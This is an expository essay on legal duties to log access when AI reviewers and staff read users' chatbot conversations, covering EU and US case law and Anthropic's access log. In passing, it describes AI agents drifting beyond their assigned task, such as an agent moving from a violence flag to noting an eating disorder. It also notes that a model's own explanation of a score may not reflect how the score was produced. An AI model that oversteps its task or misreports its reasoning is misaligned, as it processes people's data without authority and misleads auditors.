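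The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided that six files were too few for a hospital with 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. It considered random samples and checks after complaints insufficient, because log reviews have to be systematic and random samples don't target likely misuse. It approved of the hospital's plan for weekly checks of all files that staff had opened through an emergency override. Those checks covered only part of the problem, because employees are already authorized to open most of the files they can misuse.

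Haga's complaint about the labor of checking the log did not help it much. The authority judged the hospital by the current state of technology, and noted that it had not shown that other technical aids were unavailable. A company that uses AI to read conversations would find it even harder to argue that checking the log is too much work. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021) reports a similar case, a €440,000 fine for an Amsterdam hospital that had not properly checked who opened which records.

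The Haga decision also lists the five fields that a Dutch hospital's log must contain under a national standard called NEN 7513. They are the event, the date and time, the patient, the user, and the responsible user on whose behalf that user acted. The last field was presumably meant for assistants acting for their supervisors, but it would also cover an employee who gives an agent its instructions. The GDPR does not clearly require this field in sectors without a similar standard, but a chatbot company could adopt all five voluntarily.

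### What a bank's customer could learn

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pankki S* (2023) judgment concerns what an organization must tell the person whose file was opened, whereas both hospital cases concern what it must record or check. The case began in 2014, when J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked the bank who had opened his file, on what exact dates and for what purposes.

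The bank explained that J.M. had been the adviser to a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname. Its internal audit department wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest. The bank's inquiry cleared him, but the bank refused to name the employees who had consulted his data.

J.M. relied on Article 15, the right of access, which entitles people to a copy of their data and to certain facts about its use. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the bank's consultations. Opening his file was processing, and the right of access exists so that people can verify that processing was lawful. A date confirms that the processing happened and lets him check whether it was lawful at that time. Log entries also show how often and how intensively the bank consulted his data, which helps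 him judge whether the bank's stated purpose was the real one. The bank might therefore have to give him a copy of the information in its log if that was the only way to answer him fully.

Whether J.M. could have the employees' names was a harder question. Article 15 covers the "recipients" of a person's data, but the Court held that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not recipients. It accepted that the names could help J.M. check that the employees had acted with authority. But the names are also the employees' personal data, and disclosing them could infringe the employees' rights. He could have them only if they were essential to exercising his rights under the GDPR and the bank took the employees' rights into account. If he still doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from the bank.

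The access report that HHS proposed in 2011 would have given American patients the names of people who viewed their data but not the purposes, nearly the reverse of what J.M. received. The American version would be more useful to a person who suspects a particular neighbor or former partner. The European version is better for someone who wants to know what an organization has been doing with her data, which is usually the question when the reviewers are automated.

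The Court described the bank's log as a record of processing activities under Article 30, which controllers must show to the data protection authority on request. This is puzzling because in practice, and in the AEPD's description, that record is a catalogue of the kinds of processing an organization does, not a list of each time someone opened a file. Read literally, the passage could make detailed access logs compulsory for most companies. The Court did not rule that they are compulsory, and had no reason to, since the bank already had a log.

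### The same request about an automated reviewer

Suppose the screenwriter whose violent scenes set off a flag lives in Madrid and asks the chatbot company who has read her pages. The flag went to an automated reviewer, which dismissed the case.

The company owes her the dates. Reading by a model is consultation, and the reasoning in *Pankki S* doesn't depend on the reader being human. It is less clear what counts as one reading, because an agent may open the same conversation six times in a minute, or read it in pieces. The Court's interest in frequency and intensity suggests that the company's answer should at least let her distinguish a single check from a month of repeated review. Classifiers also scan ordinary messages all day, and a list of every scan would be useless to her. A sensible company would describe the scanning in general terms and list what happened after the flag, though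 the judgment doesn't address this.

The company must also tell her the purposes of the processing. "Safety and service improvement" states a purpose, but too vaguely for her to test, whereas J.M. received an explanation he could dispute. A company can give such an explanation only if its log shows which task the agent was doing. According to WiredGov, the ICO's report lists "purpose creep" among the risks of agents and connects it with their open-ended tasks. If an agent starts with a violence flag and goes on to note signs of an eating disorder, it is processing the data for a second purpose, and the log should show that.

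She can probably also obtain the reviewer's conclusions. The Court interprets personal data broadly, to include information produced by processing a person's data. A severity score, a label and a paragraph summarizing her pages are all information about her. The company may withhold parts to protect other people or its trade secrets, and national law can restrict access for purposes such as criminal investigations. But these limits are not supposed to leave her with no information at all.

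The reason for hiding names mostly disappears when the reviewer is an AI agent, because the Court was protecting employees' personal data and a model has none. An entry such as "violence triage agent, version 4" identifies nobody. But that does not automatically give her a right to see it. The agent isn't a recipient, because the GDPR's definition covers people, companies, authorities and other bodies, not software. She would have to argue that the version number is information relating to her, and that she needs it to check whether the processing was lawful. Her argument would be strong if, for example, the company had withdrawn version 4 for mistaking fiction for threats. The company might reply that details about its reviewer help people evade it, which is a serious objection to disclosing the reviewer's instructions but a weak one to disclosing a version number.

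If another company runs the agent's model, that company is a legal person and can be a recipient of the data. The Court has held in an earlier case that people may ask who the specific recipients are, and the AEPD likewise tells controllers to identify any additional recipients that an agent brings in. If an employee told the agent to read her pages, his position is much like that of the bank's auditors. The AEPD says that an agent's access to personal data may come from the system's design, its configuration or a user's prompt. It adds that prompts written by people could be the subject of a "duly justified" access request. The company should therefore record the employee's name, even though it will rarely have to give it to her.

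All of this depends on her asking. The GDPR gives the company one month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. It doesn't require the company to tell her each time it reads something, only to give her general information when it collects her data. The Court of Justice ruled on that duty to inform in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) explains, in connection with Project Lily, that the duty applies before any transfer, whether or not the recipient could identify the user. A company therefore can't leave an outside AI provider out of its privacy notice just because it removes names before sending the text.

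### The stricter rule for police

For years, European police have had an explicit duty to keep access logs. Directive 2016/680, which the EU adopted together with the GDPR, governs personal data in criminal justice. Article 25 requires automated systems to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of data. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. As far as possible, they must also identify the person who consulted or disclosed the data, and any recipients.

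The GDPR does not explicitly require logs of who has consulted a person's data. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive does, and it lets the police use them only for checking that processing was lawful, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings. Governments could delay the logging requirement for older systems where compliance would take disproportionate effort, but the last possible extension ended in May 2026.

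Even this rule assumes that a person consults the data. The directive's preamble suggests that the justification should be possible to work out from that person's identity. That may work for a detective, because a supervisor can check which cases she had that week, or ask her. But if an agent serves the whole department, its identity reveals little, so the log has to include the justification.

If a chatbot company refers a user to the Spanish police, Article 25 covers what the police do with the conversation. Only the GDPR covers the company's own reading beforehand, even though the company used that reading to decide whether to send the police anything.

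### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a rule for software that makes decisions about people as well as reading their data. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the company must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

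Companies used to be able to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having software produce a score and a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice largely ended this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

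At a hypothetical chatbot company, an automated reviewer gives each flagged account a score from 0 to 100. An employee has to approve every ban, but she handles 300 cases a day and has rejected only two of the last thousand recommendations above 90. In practice, the score decides whether an account is banned. SCHUFA involved two companies, and having only one here should make it easier to treat the score and the ban as a single automated decision. The employee's approval would matter only if she actually reviewed the cases. The AEPD says that human supervisors need the relevant data, decisions they can understand and enough time for each one. At 300 cases a day, she has less than two minutes for each.

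Whether losing an account is serious enough is debatable. Using criteria from earlier European guidelines, the AEPD considers whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behavior or choices, whether the effect is lasting, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A ban may be a nuisance to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, but it is more serious for a translator who depends on it for work. A referral to the police would probably meet the test for anybody. Dismissing a flag would normally not meet it, so the screenwriter could not use Article 22.

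Many flagged conversations concern suicide, illness or sex. Article 22 also generally prohibits automated decisions based on such sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A company that bans accounts based on a score derived from talk about self-harm would need to meet one of these conditions, and it is unlikely to get consent from a user in crisis.

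A user who does come under Article 22 is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she had to receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

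For a banned user, a good explanation might be that the reviewer gave great weight to a real school's name, and that the same scenes in an invented town would have scored below the threshold. A company could find this out by running the reviewer again with the name changed, provided it had kept the conversation, the model version and the instructions. Asking the model why it chose the score would be cheaper, but the answer might not describe the process that actually produced it. (The EU's Digital Services Act has its own rules on explaining moderation decisions.)

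The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the restrictions on automated decisions, as the law firm Howes Percival notes. The ICO plans to update its guidance on automated decisions. Its January report on agents explores four possible futures over the next two to five years and is explicitly not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy.

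### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets the most explicit logging duties for AI systems, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against trusting its output too readily, overriding it and stopping it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

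These rules will not help the screenwriter, because reviewing a chatbot's flagged conversations for safety does not seem to be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone systems that count as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The law enforcement category covers systems used by the authorities or on their behalf, so a company that screens its own users falls outside it even if it sometimes calls the police. The annex also includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. A model that infers despair from typed words is not covered, though one that analyzes voice chats might be.

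The same software can become high-risk in another setting. An agent that reads staff messages and evaluates employees' behavior would come under the employment category. An agent that police use to assess how likely the people referred to them are to commit a crime might also be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, and a supplier could argue that sorting messages for a manager is preparatory. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that assesses individual employees from their messages almost certainly profiles them. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

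The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but less than two weeks earlier the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and that the duties for stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI embedded in products start on August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

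Even when the duties start, a log could satisfy Article 12 without showing whose messages the agent opened or on whose instruction, because the article is mainly about detecting risks and monitoring how a system performs. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Six months is also a short time to keep records of access, since J.M. asked his bank about times his data had been consulted more than four years earlier.

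## Whether reading by a machine counts as access

Suppose an automated reviewer reads the screenwriter's pages, labels them fiction and closes the case, and no employee opens the conversation. Under the GDPR the company has processed her data, because consultation by a program counts as processing. Whether she has also lost privacy is a separate question, which philosophers and judges have argued about for twenty years, mostly over government surveillance. Some hold that she loses nothing until a person looks, and others that the machine's reading is already an intrusion. European human rights judges have taken a middle view, in which the intrusion starts small and grows as the material moves from collection through automated filtering to a human examiner. The view a company adopts largely determines what its access log will leave out.

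### No loss until a person looks

In December 2005, Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting communications without warrants. Within days, Posner (2005), a federal appeals judge, defended such programs in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," because a computer is not a sentient being. He thought sifting by computer protected privacy, since it kept most of the data away from intelligence officers.

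He also had little objection to officers reading what the computer picked out. The only valid reason to forbid it, he thought, was the fear that officials would use the material to blackmail or intimidate political enemies, and he considered that unlikely because the American government leaks so much. But in a follow-up that Young (2006) quotes, he acknowledged that an officer who wanted to scrutinize a conversation the program had selected would be subject to the limits of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

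Posner's comparison is fair if a person would otherwise read the same text. Most people would probably rather have a program than a contractor read their account of a divorce. More often, though, nobody would otherwise read the text, because there is too much of it. In those cases, the sifting selects the people whose text a human will read, rather than sparing anyone a human reader.

Philosophers who define privacy by access reach a similar conclusion more carefully. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut. He argues that he lost control of the diary but lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, a government that collects emails without reading them hasn't violated the writers' privacy.

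Macnish does not think this excuses the government. In another version of the story, the stranger hasn't read the diary either, but she guesses from the owner's face that it holds a secret, pretends to know it and demands £100,000. His privacy is intact, yet he is worse off than if she had read the diary out of curiosity and kept quiet. She could profit from reading it and he would be harmed, so it is sensible for him to act as if she has. People who suspect that the state holds their messages may likewise act as if it has read them, and stay away from a demonstration. Macnish concludes that taking control of someone's information can do more harm than violating their privacy.

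In these examples the diary either stays shut or has a human reader, and an automated reviewer fits neither description. Suppose the stranger photographs every page and asks a language model whether there is anything she could sell, and the model replies, "An affair, with names." She hasn't read a page, but it would be strange to say she hasn't gained access to the secret. The access account can handle this case if access means that information reaches a person by any route. A company that relies on the account would then have to treat an employee who reads an AI summary as having accessed the conversation. If the model had replied "nothing of interest" and the stranger had deleted the photographs, the diary's owner would have lost almost no privacy.

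### Consequences without a human reader

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) answered Posner with a dilemma. A machine that understands the private data it analyzes breaches privacy itself, while one that doesn't needs a person to finish the analysis, which also breaches privacy. Müller thought that computers did not understand anything, so his case rested on the person who finishes the analysis. He cited experts who considered data mining too prone to false alarms to act on alone. He also argued that a match doesn't by itself justify the human reading that follows, pointing out that almost all of the more than 200,000 people listed in a US terrorism database of the time had to be innocent.

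An automated reviewer can dismiss a case with nobody else involved, and ChatGPT will be able to end a chat on its own, so the claim that a person must finish the analysis is out of date. One could argue that a model able to judge a forty-page conversation understands it in any sense that matters, and so breaches privacy by itself. Privacy officers have to act before philosophers settle that question. The ACLU has argued that intelligence is the wrong test. A smarter observer notices more about us, including subtler things, but that isn't what makes the observation an invasion.

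In 2011 the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a test for privacy harm that does not depend on whether the reader understands what it reads. He distinguished subjective harm, the unwelcome sense of being observed, from objective harm, the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. A teenager who stops telling a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts because a program might alert his parents suffers subjective harm, even if the program never flags him. If software closes a translator's account because of something she typed, the harm is objective. Neither kind requires a human reader. But the test covers only harm, so it does not count a secret reading that changes nothing, though many users would object to one. Calo accepts that a privacy violation can occur without privacy harm.

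Control accounts of privacy do cover the secret reading. Alan Westin's 1967 formulation, which Müller quotes, defines privacy as people's claim to determine when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. A woman who describes her marriage to a chatbot to get advice has not chosen to have a reviewer search what she wrote for signs of violence. But this account covers too much, because the stranger who kept the diary shut also took control of it, even though she did its owner a favor. Some defenders have revised the account so that a merely threatened loss doesn't count. Even the revised account does little to help a company distinguish a spam filter from a model that can recommend calling the police, since users control neither.

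In *Judged by the Tin Man*, Tene and Polonetsky (2013) worry about the effects of large-scale machine analysis, including discrimination, but they consider the focus on the machine a distraction, because people decide what it does and should answer for it. For anyone designing an access log, whether the model "accessed" the pages therefore matters less than who told it to read them and what it could do with the result.

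### Child-abuse images and the private search doctrine

American judges have decided a narrow version of this question in cases about child sexual abuse images. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they don't go beyond it.

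Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder. A federal agent could look again without a warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would learn nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), private parties had opened a misdirected package of films and read the explicit labels on the boxes, but they had not watched the films. Government agents therefore needed a warrant to watch them.

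The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) describes how Google finds these images. An employee or contractor looks at an image or video once and classifies it. Google stores its hash and compares it with the hashes of files users upload. It reports matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Google sent 547,875 such reports in 2020. Sometimes no employee opens the user's file before the report goes out. An officer who then opens it may be repeating Google's search, like the agent in *Jacobsen*, or going further, like the agents who watched the films.

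Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has already matched. *Ackerman* (2016) did not settle the question. AOL's software had matched one of four attachments to an email, but an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, treated NCMEC as part of the government and held that it had gone beyond AOL's search, because the email and the other attachments could have held something private and innocent. *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020) then allowed police to open an exactly matching file without a warrant. Those courts reasoned that hash matching is so accurate that police learn nothing new by opening the file.

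The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). No one at Google or NCMEC had opened the attachments to Wilson's email. An officer opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail when he applied for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home. The court took that detail as a sign that he had learned more by opening them than he could have from Google's automated match, and it threw out the conviction. In *Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that a match may well give police sufficient grounds for a warrant but does not replace one. It reasoned that Maher kept his privacy in his own file even though a Google employee had once looked at someone else's copy of the image.

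*United States v. Lowers*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in March 2026, shows why a record of who opened which file can matter. Google flagged 156 of a user's files, and an employee viewed 31 of them. Police later opened at least three of the other 125, according to *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026). The court held that the police violated the Fourth Amendment by opening those files. According to DLG Learning Center's *Legal Update United States v. Lowers*, the detective saw what the images showed, whereas the algorithm had revealed nothing about the images themselves.

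The Fourth Circuit had compared a hash to the label on a film box. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected that comparison in *United States v. Brillhart*. The judges considered a hash to be the picture's content in another form, because a computer calculates it from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture. They also thought a computer comparing hashes was less likely to make a mistake than a person comparing two pictures. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to take a side. The Google software that flagged Johnson's videos also catches partial and slightly altered copies, and the judges knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to inexact matches.

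The disagreement has helped few defendants. In *Maher*, *Lowers* and *Johnson*, the courts upheld the use of the evidence for other reasons, such as an officer's good faith. Police can't count on that outcome, though. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District Holds That Investigators Violated 4th Amendment* (2025) reports on a federal case in which the court found a violation and did not accept good faith as an excuse.

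Oddly, users get less protection in these cases when judges count the machine's reading as access. The Eleventh Circuit reasons that the match has already exposed the file, so the police may open it without a warrant. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits reason that no person has yet looked at this user's file, so the user still has some privacy for a warrant to protect. The courts that protect users most are therefore closest to Posner on whether reading by a machine counts as access.

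None of these rulings fits an automated reviewer of conversations. A hash match shows that a file is identical to one a person has already judged, whereas a model that flags a new conversation classifies content that no person has judged. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement. An officer who receives a chat that only a model has read would therefore take a risk by opening it without a warrant.

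Judge Randolph agreed with the outcome in *Johnson* but would have gone further than his colleagues. He saw no reasonable expectation of privacy, because Google had told its users that it looked for child pornography and would report it. The Fourth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Lowers*. As the law firm ZwillGen explains, users who agree to a company's scanning keep their protection against the government. Randolph also thought it made no difference that no person at Google had viewed the files, and he compared Google's algorithms to the dogs police use to detect drugs.

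The comparison to a drug-sniffing dog works for hash matching, because the dog's alert reveals only that drugs are probably present and a match reveals only the presence of a known image. It doesn't work for a reviewer that summarizes conversations, which will find the user's divorce and illness along with any threat. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier argues that computers differ from dogs in another way. We don't mind a dog watching us because it can't tell anyone, but a computer can keep a record or alert a person, and we can't check whether it has.

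### Tips that nobody had viewed

The Guardian reported in January 2024 that AI-generated tips from social media companies were delaying child-abuse investigations. If nobody at the company had viewed the material, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the police could not open it without a warrant, which could take days or weeks to obtain. The software made it easy to send more tips, but investigators could not tell how urgent a case was from an unopened file.

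A company can avoid the delay by having an employee open each file before reporting it. The user loses little privacy if the file is an exact copy of a known image, though viewing it is hard on the employee. The user loses much more if the file is a long conversation. Part of the reason for reading it would be to spare the police from having to seek a warrant, which is a poor reason on its own. A better reason is that the employee may discover that the software was wrong.

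Whichever policy a company chooses, its log has to show which files a person opened before the report went out. The reports about Johnson noted that no Google employee had viewed his files. Because of that note, a prosecutor sent the detective, who had already opened a few files, to get a warrant, but a magistrate told him he didn't need one. If a company wrongly reports that an employee viewed a file, police may open it without a warrant and put the evidence at risk. The log also needs a separate entry for each file. In *Lowers*, a single entry for the whole report would have obscured the difference between the 31 files that an employee had seen and the 125 that nobody had.

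### Scanning everyone to find a few

A search of a large database affects many people whose records no person will see. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for the location of every phone within 150 meters of the bank around the time of the crime. More than 500 million people had switched on the Google service that held this data. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 of them, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data from Google.

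Chatrie's lawyers had also argued that scanning the whole database made the warrant unconstitutionally broad. Tech Policy Press' *SCOTUS's Signals in Chatrie and on the Potential Limits of Location Tracking* reports that justices objected at the hearing that software, not people, had done the scanning. The decision left the appeals court to judge whether each step of the warrant was valid. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about other large database searches, such as warrants to identify everyone who searched Google for certain words.

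US military intelligence agencies used to have a rule close to Posner's view. Under Defense Department regulations from 1982, an agency had "collected" information only when an employee received it for official use. Data acquired electronically counted only after the agency had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore store many messages without having "collected" them under the rule. In 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, used a similar idea to defend his statement to Congress that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. He compared collecting data to taking a book off a library shelf and opening it.

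The department replaced the definition in August 2016. Information now counts as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it, unless it only passes through a computer system for a moment. The change affects other duties that depend on when collection happens, such as limits on how long an agency may keep Americans' data. A chatbot company that counts access only when an employee opens a conversation uses something like the 1982 rule. It could truthfully report a few hundred accesses in a month when its models had read millions of conversations.

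### An intrusion that grows by stages

The European Court of Human Rights took the middle view in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about Britain's bulk interception of communications. It divided the process into four stages: an agency intercepts and briefly keeps the communications, runs search terms over them, has analysts examine what the search selects, and then keeps, uses or shares the results. The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, but that the interference increases with each one. Intercepting a message and discarding it at once is not a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines a particular person's communications.

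Britain lost the case because no independent body had approved the interception and the government had too little control over the choice of search terms. The judges also expected intelligence services to keep detailed records at each stage so that supervisors could check their work. This is more demanding than Posner's view, under which privacy would not require records of the automated stages.

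The four stages are based on the assumption that the machine filters crudely and the analyst examines thoroughly. That holds when the machine uses search terms, but a language model could read whole conversations at the second stage, infer who is ill or having an affair, and pass one sentence to an analyst. Most of the examination would then happen before a person was involved. The idea that intrusion grows in stages is still sound, but the stages should depend on how much the reader, whether a person or a program, can infer and do.

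The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about automated analysis. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered a French law that let the government require telecom providers to screen all their users' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The Court held that the screening seriously interfered with users' rights, regardless of how the authorities later used the data, because it covered everybody. A government may order such screening only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review.

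The same judgment requires two kinds of notice. When the authorities screen everybody's data, they need only publish general information. If someone's data matches and they identify that person to analyze the data in more depth, they must notify the person individually once doing so no longer endangers the authorities' work. A chatbot company could easily adopt a similar division, although the ruling concerns state surveillance and doesn't require it to.

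The Court also requires a human check. In Opinion 1/15 (2017), on a planned agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada, it reasoned that automated analysis always has some margin of error, so a person must re-examine each match before the authorities take any measure against the passenger. The Court repeated this requirement in *La Quadrature du Net* and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which concerned the EU's own rules on passenger data. Under those rules, at least five out of six people whom the automated system picked out in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human involvement.

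Posner treated human inspection as the point where privacy comes into question, while the Court of Justice treats it as a safeguard. Both positions make sense. An official who re-examines matches will mostly see the data of innocent travelers, but this small intrusion may spare them an interrogation. A company that stops human review of flagged conversations to protect its users' privacy also removes a check on the model's mistakes. It would be reasonable to let the model dismiss most cases on its own and require a person to read the relevant pages before any ban or referral.

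### What each view means for the log

If privacy is lost only when a person looks, a company needs to log only human readings. Anthropic, for example, excludes automated processing from its access logs. Such a log is short, and a user can understand it. To be consistent, though, it should also record when employees read a model's summary or tell a model what to look for. Even then, it would have no entry for the screenwriter, so she could not find out that a model had judged her pages. If that model systematically mistook fiction for threats, or threats for fiction, an auditor would have no record of individual cases to check for the pattern.

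Someone who regards every machine reading as a loss of control might want to log them all alike. Suppose a user sends 30 messages a day and five classifiers scan each one. Her log would gain 150 entries a day, or almost 55,000 a year, and she would struggle to find the one entry showing that an employee opened her conversation. A security team could search the log with software, so the volume is a bigger problem in a log shown to users than in one a company keeps internally. The log would also create a privacy risk because it would record in detail when she used the service.

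Logging machine readings according to their consequences fits the European idea of stages and Calo's account of harm. Scans that led to no action would need only general records, while a reading that led to a ban, a score or a referral would get a full entry. But nobody knows the consequences when the reading starts. A company that waited for the outcome would also tend to omit dismissals, which leave the least trace elsewhere. The Supreme Court made the related point in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds."

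It would be better to decide whether a machine's reading counts as access by what the machine can do. An automated reviewer that can dismiss a case, write a summary or recommend a ban would get a full log entry every time it opened a conversation, even if it did nothing, but a filter that can only block spam would not. The screenwriter's record would then show that a reviewer had read her pages on a certain date and closed the case.

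Classifiers that scan every message are a difficult case, because each one can start a review or rule one out. Logging every scan would bring back the 55,000 lines. A company could instead record each classifier's version and threshold, count how many messages it scanned and flagged, and keep a small random sample of messages that scored just below the threshold for auditors to check. That sample would contain private conversations that nothing had flagged, and if a person read them, the log should record that too.

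## What AI providers' access logs record today

Anthropic and Google Cloud offer business customers a log that shows when the provider's own staff opened their data. Microsoft and OpenAI don't appear to offer one for their abuse reviews. All four companies also use software to look for misuse, but customers can almost never see a record of what it read. Google Cloud makes one clear exception, for AI agents that do support work.

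### Anthropic's Access Transparency

Suppose the hospital with the chart-summarizing agent runs it on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model. The hospital can ask for the log described in Anthropic's *Access Transparency*. If Anthropic considers the hospital eligible, the log's entries appear in the feed that already records the hospital's own activity.

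Each entry, called an event, records that someone at Anthropic viewed a prompt or a response. The internal tools that give access to this content create the event automatically, so logging doesn't depend on the reviewer. In Anthropic's sample event, someone from the Safeguards team viewed a message on June 8, 2026, at 17:12:06, and the system recorded the view three seconds later.

The event includes the message number and the customer number, but not the message text. The hospital can trace the message to the knee patient's chart only if it saved the message number with her record. Otherwise, it may learn only that someone at Anthropic read one of its messages.

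The event also names a department but not an employee. The format includes a field for an email address, but Anthropic always leaves it empty. If the hospital sees ten events from Safeguards, it can't tell whether ten people each read one message or one person read ten. It has to trust Anthropic to notice an employee who is looking up a former partner. J.M. got a similar compromise from his bank, which had to give him dates and purposes but not, as a rule, names.

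Anthropic uses four reason codes. Two are for employees viewing content, either for a safety review or while investigating an incident that affects the customer. The other two are for content Anthropic preserved, either for an investigation of a policy violation or as evidence for a child-safety report. Anthropic calls the list closed and promises to update the page if it adds a code. "Safety review" covers any investigation of safety or of a breach of the usage policy, and the event has no case number, so the hospital learns little more than the general reason. There is no code for legal demands, so either Anthropic employees don't view covered content to answer court orders, or such a view would be logged under a code that doesn't quite describe it.

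Events can take up to two business days to arrive, so the hospital may not see until Tuesday that an employee viewed a message on Friday. Anthropic warns customers not to treat the feed as an alarm. Late events are also easy to miss because they carry the time when Anthropic recorded them. A program that asks every hour for events recorded in the past hour will skip one that appears a day later, so customers have to search the previous two business days each time.

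The log covers Claude's main API, the programming agent Claude Code when a customer runs it with an API key, and a version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. It leaves out Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Work and all the consumer plans, so the screenwriter could not get it for her own Claude account. It also leaves out customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, whom Anthropic refers to those companies' controls.

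Anthropic keeps an internal record too. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which concerns business customers who previously had Anthropic keep nothing, the company promises to log every human access to the conversations it now retains from its most capable models. Reviewers can't change or suppress those entries. But customers see events only if they qualify for Access Transparency and ask for it, so Anthropic may hold a complete record of staff access that the customer never sees. (Customers who do have the feed can also use a tamper-evident log, now in beta, to check whether anyone has altered or deleted events.)

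### What an empty feed means

Anthropic acknowledges that the log covers only human access: "An empty feed means no human at Anthropic has viewed your content." Even when the feed is empty, classifiers and other automated safety systems may have read all of the content. Anthropic explains that these systems process content in a secured pipeline where no person can interact with it.

That explanation suits a classifier. It is less clear whether the log would record an employee asking an AI agent to read a customer's messages and report back. Anthropic defines the logged event as a manual view, but the employee may never open a message, and Anthropic's documentation does not cover this case.

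Anthropic does log one action that an automated system can start, which is preserving content beyond the normal retention period. This happens rarely, for example when a safety review has confirmed severely harmful material that investigators still need. The customer gets a preservation event whether a person or an automated system started the preservation. If the customer encrypts its stored data with a key it controls, Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved content so that it no longer depends on that key. This prevents a customer under investigation from ending the investigation by withdrawing the key.

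The preservation event has the same fields as an event for a human view, and none of them shows whether a person or a program made the decision. Anthropic's sample lists the Safeguards department. A customer could make an informed guess by searching the feed for other events with the same message number. Once the two business days have passed, a preservation event with no matching view suggests that a program acted alone, because preservation normally follows human review.

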